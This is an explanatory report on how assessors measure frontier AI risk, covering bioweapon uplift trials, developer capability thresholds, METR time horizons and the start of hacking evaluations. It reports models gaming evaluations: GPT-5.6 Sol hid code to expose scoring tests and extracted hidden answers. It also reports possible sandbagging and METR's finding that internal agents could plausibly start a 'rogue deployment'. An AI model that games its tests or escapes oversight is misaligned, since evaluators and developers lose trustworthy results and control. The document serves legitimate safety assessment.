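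Under this rule, an assessor can leave out the agency tests for a model whose output cannot express a step in a plan, such as a classifier that labels X-rays. The assessor can also leave them out for a model that has failed a short trial in a good scaffold, on tasks much easier than any in the threat pathways. If the model's weights are published, that trial should include some agent training. Limited access can also justify postponing the tests. Google may skip its full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. A general language model sold through a programming interface meets none of these conditions, even if its developer calls it a tool that only answers.

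### Misuse without agency

A model that qualifies as a pure tool still needs to be tested for expertise. Removing goals addresses loss of control because a system without goals has no reason to deceive its operators or resist shutdown. But a person misusing the model already has a goal and needs only correct answers from it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that a user could exploit Scientist AI to design a biological weapon, improve an explosive or write propaganda. Bengio and colleagues likewise exclude deliberate misuse from their safety argument. Chin divides countermeasures the same way, listing non-agentic AI under risks where the AI acts and capability evaluations under risks where humans act, such as chemical and biological weapons.

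The honest, well-calibrated estimates that make Scientist AI attractive could even make misuse worse, for example by helping an attacker judge which of two ways to make a toxin is more likely to work. As a defence, Bengio proposes having a second copy of the system estimate the probability that an answer will lead to harm, and withholding the answer if that probability is too high. This could stop many obviously dangerous requests, but it is less useful against dual-use questions, where the harm depends on who is asking. Someone who has the weights can also run the system without the second copy.

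## Measuring expert help with biological and chemical weapons

Biological and chemical weapons are the main case in which a model's expertise alone could help someone cause severe harm. Assessors can't use a real weapon to test how much a model helps (its "uplift"), so they use substitutes, ranging from written exams to trials in which untrained people do laboratory work. Each substitute answers only part of the question.

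### From uplift to expected harm

In its simplest form, uplift is a difference between two probabilities. Let p₀ be the chance that an attempt succeeds with the tools people had before, and p₁ the chance when they have the model as well:

uplift = p₁ − p₀

Multiplying this by the number of attempts, N, and the damage from one success, D, gives the expected added harm:

expected added harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × D

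Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 untrained people try to make a certain poison over ten years, and that each success kills 100 people. If 1 per cent of them would succeed without a model and 3 per cent with one, the expected added harm is 50 × 0.02 × 100, or 100 deaths. If the model instead raised the chance of success from 0.01 to 0.03 per cent, the expected added harm would be one death. The model triples the chance in both cases, so readers can learn very little about harm from a ratio reported without its starting point.

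The formula assumes that the model changes only the odds, but the model might also encourage more people to try. If 25 more people made an attempt in the first case, expected deaths would rise by 175, from 50 to 225. Laboratory tests can inform the two probabilities, but N and D have to come from intelligence work, history and guesswork.

Forecasters seem to expect AI uplift to increase the risk of actual harm much less than it improves novices' performance. They predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift among novices, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. That is plausible, because novices with chatbots are only one possible source of such an outbreak.

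### What the cheaper tests can show

The cheapest test is an exam. SecureBio, a non-profit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. About three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of it, while recent models working alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

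The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats the score as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack. The report uses only the text questions, because 172 of the 279 questions in its version of the test need images. Its score is therefore not comparable with scores on the whole test.

A low score on such an exam is fairly good evidence that a model can't help much with that kind of problem, provided the assessor got the model to perform as well as it can. A high score is weaker evidence of danger because a person still has to ask the right question, recognise a good answer and carry it out. The exam also becomes less useful once every new model beats the experts.

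In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge its answers. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that several of these specialists described their results to the New York Times. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said one chatbot gave him steps he hadn't thought to ask about. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

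Red-teaming can uncover a kind of help that no exam writer thought of, but it has no control group, so it can't measure p₁ − p₀. Unlike a novice, an expert also knows which questions to ask and which answers to throw away. The companies' reply is also incomplete, because a novice may be unable to find public information or to tell which parts of it belong together.

Protocol tasks are closer to actual laboratory work. The assessor asks the model to write a protocol, which is a set of instructions for an experiment, or to find the fault in one. According to the Hindustan Times, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably generate protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. The institute has also reported that some models troubleshoot better than PhD-level experts. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8 per cent on a set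 of protocol questions, below the expert baseline of 54 per cent. Even when a grader thinks a protocol is feasible, that doesn't show that someone could follow it successfully.

None of these tests includes the person the model is supposed to help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 biology novices and compared those who had several models with those who had only the internet. The participants worked on eight sets of computer-based problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had completed four of the sets, and novices with models outscored them on three.

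Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. So users were not getting all they could from the models, and uplift could grow as people get better at using them, even if the models stop improving. Despite the safeguards, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information. But only ten people completed the written and multiple-choice sets, and everyone knew which condition they were in. The problems were also chosen because a computer can mark the answers, which is not true of most laboratory work.

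### Novices in a laboratory

Only one large trial has tested novices in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Four in five were undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

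From June to August 2025 the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers gave them goals and safety training, but no protocols or lessons in using the equipment. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous exchanges. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The tasks were a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and they used a virus that is not known to cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

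| Measure | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Core success that the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |

On the main measure, the group with models did slightly worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Its success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, more than doubling it, or anything in between.

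The group with AI models did better on most of the finer measures, including four of the five tasks, and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. It also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that models help at all at 85.5 per cent. This analysis was post hoc, so it deserves less weight than the main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance.

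The evidence is too weak to justify reassurance based on the 5.2 and 6.6 per cent figures or alarm based on the 1.42.

The trial can't show that models are safe, mainly because so few people finished. One or two more successes in either group would have changed the comparison noticeably. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The measured uplift is −1.4 percentage points, and a rough calculation from the counts puts the uncertainty at about 7 points either way, so the trial could easily have missed an uplift of 5 points. In the invented poisoning example, 5 points would mean 250 deaths. The models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues advise against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

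The study also cannot show that models are dangerous. The pooled interval includes no effect and even a negative one, and its upper end suggests that the typical effect in mid-2025 was less than threefold. The participants did not have to set up a laboratory or buy the materials, and the researchers had split the workflow into separate tasks for them. Completing all three tasks would still have left them far from having a weapon.

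### Unskilled hands or bad advice

How far the result applies to newer models depends on why the participants failed. They may have lacked tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't easily put into words, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Better text would not help much with that. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, which fits this explanation. The other possibility is that the models gave wrong advice, and that newer ones would do better.

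Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' chats and notebooks to find out. They looked at the DNA task, in which people had to choose the right materials on a computer before doing anything by hand. According to the original records, 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials, but only 12 of them (21 per cent) succeeded, which makes the hands-on work look like the obstacle.

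But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. In the reanalysis, only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. Those who chose correctly may also have had more manual skill, so the others would not necessarily have done as well with the right choices. Still, a large share of the failures happened before manual skill could have mattered, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

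This makes the trial a poor guide to current models. A repeat with newer models could well find more uplift, but nobody appears to have published one. Developers release several new models in the months it takes to plan and run a trial, so even a prompt repeat would produce results for models that had already been replaced. Money is less of an obstacle than it was, because the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

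### Where developers set their thresholds

Developers have to decide what a model's results mean before the evidence is complete. OpenAI and Anthropic each define two levels for biological and chemical weapons. The lower level covers helping people of modest skill, and the upper level covers new weapons. Google sets critical capability levels, and its 2026 framework adds tracked levels. The table gives Google's critical level in its September 2025 wording. The Anthropic rows follow the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the names CB-1 and CB-2 come from its model reports.

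| Level | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or no human at all | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole production cycle without a person |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (non-novel weapons) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining, and then using, weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
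| Anthropic, CB-2 (novel weapons) | A well-resourced team | Designing and using a new weapon without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists |
| Google, critical | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale |

Anthropic describes CB-2 in unusual detail. The team might have millions of dollars and several recent PhDs, the specialists might number in the hundreds worldwide, and the weapon would have to be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

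None of the levels is defined by a numerical amount of uplift. OpenAI asks whether the help is "meaningful" and Anthropic whether it is significant, so it is unclear whether 1.42 times, with that interval, would be enough under either standard. Google's wording is closest to the formula because it refers to expected harm, but someone still has to estimate the attempts and the damage. In practice, companies have acted when they could no longer rule a level out, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all did in 2025. This is a sensible response to weak evidence, but it means that "treated as CB-1" is a decision about precautions, not a finding that the model has helped anyone reach that level.

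Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 and gave it the same protections as Opus 5. Claude Opus 5.5 is the successor to Opus 5 and belongs to the same generation as Sonnet 5.5, so one would expect it to be at least CB-1. The classifications of the other two models can't show whether Opus 5.5 is close to CB-2.

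The upper level is already hard to judge. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same decision on Mythos 5.1 in September. MCNAIR, reviewing the public evidence, pointed out that this decision rested heavily on evaluations that people have to run by hand, and called for third-party tests. The newest automated test for CB-2 that it found dated from May. Manual evaluations need specialists, who are scarce by the threshold's own definition.

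Each level calls for a set of safeguards. For CB-1, Anthropic promises filters that are hard to bypass, exemptions only for trusted users, continual testing for ways around the filters, and security against theft of the weights. Anthropic released its September model in two forms, according to its *System Card* (2026): Claude Fable 5.1, for general use with extra safeguards in biology, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards. The threshold therefore describes what the weights can do, but the risk to the public also depends on which form people can access.

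Such protections work only while the developer keeps the weights private. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra reports that several models with published weights were nearly as capable as the leading ones, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap.

### When the model also does the work

Every level in the table except OpenAI's Critical level concerns only help for people. A model can reach the Critical level by meeting either of two conditions. It meets the first if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, which is a matter of expertise. It meets the second if someone can connect it to tools and equipment and it then completes the full engineering or production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. The second condition requires both expertise and agency, and exam questions could not establish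 that a model meets it.

The High level mentions no agency, but giving a model tools can still affect whether it qualifies. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks, as High in this area. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm, and acted as a precaution. An agent that looks up papers and checks its own calculations can give a novice better advice than the same weights in a chat window, so agency can increase uplift even when a human does all the laboratory work. (Whether OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment depends on a separate rule about autonomy.)

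*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) tested agents on three tasks that need both biology and programming: designing pieces of DNA, getting a sequence past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and writing code for a liquid-handling laboratory robot. Human experts with PhDs or similar experience, given up to five hours for each task, scored an average of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1. All eight models did better than the median expert on every task, and some had perfect scores on the first or the third.

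The models did worst on the task about supplier checks, which has no published method, and several of the newest models refused it. Liu and colleagues conclude that models apply established methods at an expert's level but are weaker at solving new problems. If that holds more widely, agents are nearer to the thresholds for known weapons than to those for novel ones. The human scores may understate the experts' laboratory skill, because some of their errors were in programming, and a biologist who can't write code for a robot can still do lab work by hand.

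They then tried the robot code in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the program from the kit's instructions and photographs of the robot's work surface. A human assistant told the model what each well held, loaded the program and passed back any error messages. All three attempts produced correctly assembled DNA. The model did better than in simulation, probably because the assistant kept returning errors until the program ran, whereas in simulation the model often failed to check its own work. A simple scaffold could return the errors just as well.

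Larger projects have automated more of the cycle of planning an experiment and learning from its results. In work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, OpenAI tested how GPT-5 proposes laboratory ideas, analyses the results and tries again. GPT-5 later ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a target protein by 40 per cent, according to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*. The work was benign, and people presumably built, stocked and repaired the laboratory. But GPT-5 used the results of earlier experiments to choose the next ones, a task that used to need a trained scientist every day.

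Agents can also do much of the searching that comes before an experiment. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes how, in September 2026, Anthropic set 950 agents to search a DNA database for unusual examples of one kind of enzyme. After 21 hours, one of them found a promising pattern. Nobody has yet established what the sequences do, and a researcher at the University of Copenhagen says he had already found the same thing.

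Besides language models, the relevant software includes biological design tools, which are models trained on genetic or protein sequences that propose new ones. An analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used two biological design tools to design complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that infect bacteria. These tools need a skilled user, but an agent that can run them could take that user's place. An assessor who tests the language model and the design tool separately would miss what they can do together.

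### What still needs a person

Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence that an agent has started a biological weapons project, bought the materials or made a dangerous organism in unsupervised experiments. People still have to obtain the materials, keep a laboratory running and do the many jobs for which no robot is set up. The later steps are testing the organism, turning it into a weapon and releasing it. RAND calls getting information from a model one small step in this long process, and says that the risk across the whole process is very hard to test.

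People disagree about how reassuring this is. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that if a plan has seven steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of working, the whole plan succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. Help with a few steps leaves the overall chance very low. For instance, raising one step to 90 per cent brings it to only 1.4 per cent. But gains at every step compound. If all seven rise to 70 per cent, the overall chance is about 8 per cent, ten times the original. The laboratory trial found small gains at nearly every step, though they are too uncertain to use in this calculation. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, but someone who is good at one laboratory task is probably good at the next.

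Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object to relying on inexperience at all. Drawing on the 60 or so years of laboratory work that they and their co-authors have done between them, they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half the novices without AI learnt to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard. It also supports Olvera, because hardly anyone completed all three core tasks. The two positions are mostly about different weapons. A novel pathogen requires many more skills than a simple attack, so an assessor should estimate the bottlenecks separately for each pathway.

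Automated laboratories could reduce the need for skilled lab workers, but they also involve other people who can stop an attack. The owner of a robotic laboratory can check customers and refuse jobs, and DNA suppliers can screen orders. An attacker with a private robot avoids the owner's check but still has to stock and maintain the machine. To assess OpenAI's second Critical condition, the assessor therefore needs a record of everything people did during a test, including loading samples and clearing jams, because the system has not yet shown that it can work without that help.

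## Measuring how long a system can work without help

What a system can do alone is easier to test when all the work takes place on a computer, because an evaluator can give an agent a task, leave it running and check the result. METR used tests of this kind to build the best-known measure, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents seemed to struggle more to string many actions together than to find the skill or knowledge for any single step. Ranking tasks by length was therefore a way to measure agency, although the tasks also require expertise.

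Time horizons measure task length by how long a skilled person would need to do the work, but people often mistake them for the time an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in half an hour. The same agent might also run for a whole weekend on a harder task without producing anything.

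### From timed tasks to a curve

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that METR updates, METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, it counts the task as two hours long. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses estimates.

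METR then connects the model to a scaffold, adjusts the setup using a few practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in a separate test set. Software scores most results, and human reviewers check runs in which the agent may have cheated.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, to the successes and failures. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve depends on the logarithm of human time, so going from 10 to 20 minutes counts as much as going from 10 to 20 hours. With t for the length of a task, h for the 50% horizon and β for the slope:

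P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50 per cent. The larger β is, the faster success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the length at which the model succeeds with any other probability q:

ln t = ln h − ln(q / (1 − q)) / β

### What one model's curve implies

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two values determine the curve's slope, β. With the horizons in minutes, ln(289/27) is 2.37 and ln(0.8/0.2) is 1.39, so β is 1.39/2.37, or about 0.58. The curve then gives a success rate for every other task length.

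| Length of task for a skilled person | Success rate on the curve | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% | Extrapolated |
| 7 minutes | 90% | Calculated from the slope |
| 27 minutes | 80% | Reported |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | Reported |
| 40 hours | 22% | Extrapolated |
| 160 hours (a month's work) | 11% | Extrapolated |

The seven-second figure for Opus 4.5 depends partly on the model's results on tasks lasting hours, because the curve has a single slope. It therefore doesn't show that the model was dependable only for tasks of seven seconds. METR declines to report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result. If one task in a hundred has a faulty marking script, even a perfect model will score only 99%.

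The straight-line assumption behind the formula is also doubtful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and allowed a curved relation between human time and difficulty. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and outside that range it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 falls in the range where difficulty hardly rises, so a small change in success rate can change the estimated horizon a lot.

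The human times also contain errors. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out everyone who gave up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took failed attempts into account and found horizons 28 to 47 per cent longer. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate, however, changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than estimates of one model's horizon in hours.

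### Running out of long tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. Recent models fail too few of the tasks in its suite. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human completion times for many of the longest tasks are guesses. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence for an upper limit on its horizon.

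For the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound of "at least 16 hours", and it now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. More short tasks wouldn't help, because Opus 4.6 already completed 98 per cent of the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes, and those results show almost nothing about its limit, according to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. The essay calls for tasks of 16 hours to five days and argues that money would solve the problem. Money would help, but if three professionals each try a five-day task, METR has to pay for 15 working days to measure the length of one task, and some of the professionals may not finish.

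Cheating made the next measurement even harder. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores runs that involve cheating.

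| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. Counting attempts that exploited the test as failures may understate ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task legitimately. Counting them as successes credits the model with solving problems it didn't solve. The ability to exploit a test still matters to a risk assessor, because an agent working against its operators would not follow the rules of the task.

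METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse when success takes judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, for instance, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon per model cannot show this difference, so an assessor needs separate results for the kinds of work in each threat pathway.

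### From a horizon to a judgement about risk

A horizon becomes evidence about risk only when an assessor connects it to a threat pathway. METR did this for GPT-5 in August 2025, when it estimated the model's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. The two threats were AI systems automating AI research and "rogue replication", in which systems copy themselves and run outside human control. METR's argument had roughly this form:

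1. Both threats require a system to complete projects much longer than the model's horizon.
2. The measured horizon is not a serious underestimate.
3. Further incremental development of similar models will not close the gap.
4. GPT-5 and its near successors are therefore unlikely to pose either threat.

For the second premise, METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review suggested that the model was not deliberately underperforming, but it also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist about facts that could have made the results misleading. METR included further development in the assessment because a model can be dangerous inside a company before its release. METR did not assess GPT-5's alignment or its potential for misuse, including with biological and chemical weapons. A short horizon would have been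 weak evidence that the risk of misuse was low, because expert advice alone can be enough to enable it.

In November 2025 METR extended the argument to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon it estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement because the horizon was on trend and OpenAI had made no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives.

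The first premise is the hardest to support. Nobody has watched an AI system fully automate AI research, so assessors have to estimate the horizon required. In 2025 a rough estimate was enough because the margin was wide. Suppose a threat requires a 50% horizon of 160 hours, a month's work. GPT-5's horizon was 70 times shorter, so even a large error would not have changed the conclusion. For Opus 4.6, the upper end of the interval was 66 hours. Multiplying that by 2.3 to allow for error in the human times gives about 152 hours, just below the 160-hour threshold.

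With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could no longer use the time horizon as evidence. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. From this it inferred that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research or reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That inference is reasonable only while the other leading models are themselves safely below the threshold. OpenAI had to approve the published report, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

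METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally in February and March 2026 plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people knowing. Starting a rogue deployment is much easier than sustaining one, so this finding does not contradict the judgement about Sol. In May, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that the risk from automated research was low. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes to examine incidents inside companies, whether agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up research. Time horizons can contribute to these investigations but can't replace them.

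### What a failed attempt costs

The choice between a 50% and an 80% horizon should depend on what happens when the system fails. An agent trying passwords on thousands of neglected computers can fail on most of them and carry on, so even a low success rate may be enough. An agent sabotaging its developer's code may lose its access after one failed attempt. The 80% horizon is the better guide for such sabotage, though even 80% may be too low because errors compound over a long plan.

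METR's tasks rarely test agents in unforgiving conditions. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own account of how the tasks differ from real work: very few penalise mistakes, none involves other autonomous agents, and few require the agent to use a limited resource sparingly. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about large-scale automation or catastrophe. This conclusion is too strong, because an agent that can't complete a long task under forgiving conditions is unlikely to manage it while defenders are looking for it. The unrealistic conditions make a high score less reliable as evidence that an agent is capable of such tasks, but they do much less to undermine a low score as evidence that it isn't.

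Retries also help less than one would expect from a 50 per cent success rate. If every attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance, ten attempts would almost guarantee success. But on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task had an independent 50 per cent chance, ten attempts would raise the share of tasks completed from 50 to only about 67 per cent, because GPT-5 would still fail the third it always fails.

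The length of the whole operation can also mislead, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A campaign of many short, independent attacks might therefore need only a short horizon, even if it would keep a human team busy for a year. The assessor has to compare the horizon with the longest piece of work in the pathway that can't be split up. Evaluators measure horizons for hacking separately.

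A time horizon measured on software tasks also does not carry over directly to other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, and found similar exponential trends but different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model that can do a day's programming may therefore be unable to do an hour of persuading suppliers, and a pathway that needs both will be limited by the weaker skill.

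### How much autonomy people give agents

Companies have begun to publish how agents perform on their own staff's work, which is messier than benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varied by kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs models for users.

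Fitting METR's curve to the two October figures, using the geometric midpoint of each range, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The fit rests on only two points, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also arrives at an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes for Google. Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from a general capability index are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's.

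Part of that gap exists because the two kinds of hours mean different things. METR's testers are new to each task, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. Even if this explains a factor of ten, the benchmark still overstates performance at work by three or four times. Whether to compare a system with newcomers or experts depends on the threat. An intruder in an unfamiliar network has as little background as METR's testers, whereas a system automating a company's research would have to match people who know the code. An intruder's program also has to work only once and doesn't need a colleague's approval.

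Researchers at OpenAI now leave agents to do a lot of work unattended. The agents' working time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The higher figure is nearly 46 hours, so a researcher who spent eight hours watching one agent at a time would see less than a fifth of the work live. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. An assessor therefore can't assume that a person reads each command, even when most of the longer tasks still fail. The figures don't cover how many of the results people check afterwards or how often they stop an agent.

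At Anthropic, people seem to remain more involved. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined the company's research between August and October 2026 and was told that it advances mainly with AI assistance, with few fully autonomous contributions. Even so, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at almost twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the published report lacks most of the evidence METR considered most useful, because Anthropic removed it. If the estimates are roughly right, AI can speed up AI research considerably while people still direct the work, so a short time horizon would not rule out that pathway.

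## Assessing hacking, from advice to autonomous attacks

In biology, someone still has to turn a model's advice into laboratory work, but every step of a hacking operation can take place on a computer. An assessor therefore has to ask how much of an attack the model carries out itself.

### What the person still supplies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how the tests progressed from probing models in a chat window to short practical challenges and then to attacks on simulated networks. The tests correspond roughly to four stages, with a person doing less at each successive stage.

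| Stage | What the model does | What the person still supplies | Usual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering security questions | Explains methods and suggests next steps | The target, a judgement of each answer, every command | Question sets |
| Finding a flaw | Examines software and reports a weakness | The software, a check that the flaw is real, the attack itself | Flaw-finding tasks on practice or real software |
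| Writing working attack code | Turns the flaw into a program that exploits it | A way to reach the target, the decision to attack, everything after the break-in | Capture-the-flag tasks |
| Running a whole operation | Explores a network, breaks into machines and moves between them | The goal, the tools, the budget and often the first foothold | Simulated networks, called cyber ranges |

For the first stage, evaluators commonly ask a model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically, a method AISI reviewed in 2024. Like the virology exam, this measures only knowledge. A high score is reasonable evidence that the model could advise someone who already knows how to use a terminal and would notice when a command failed.

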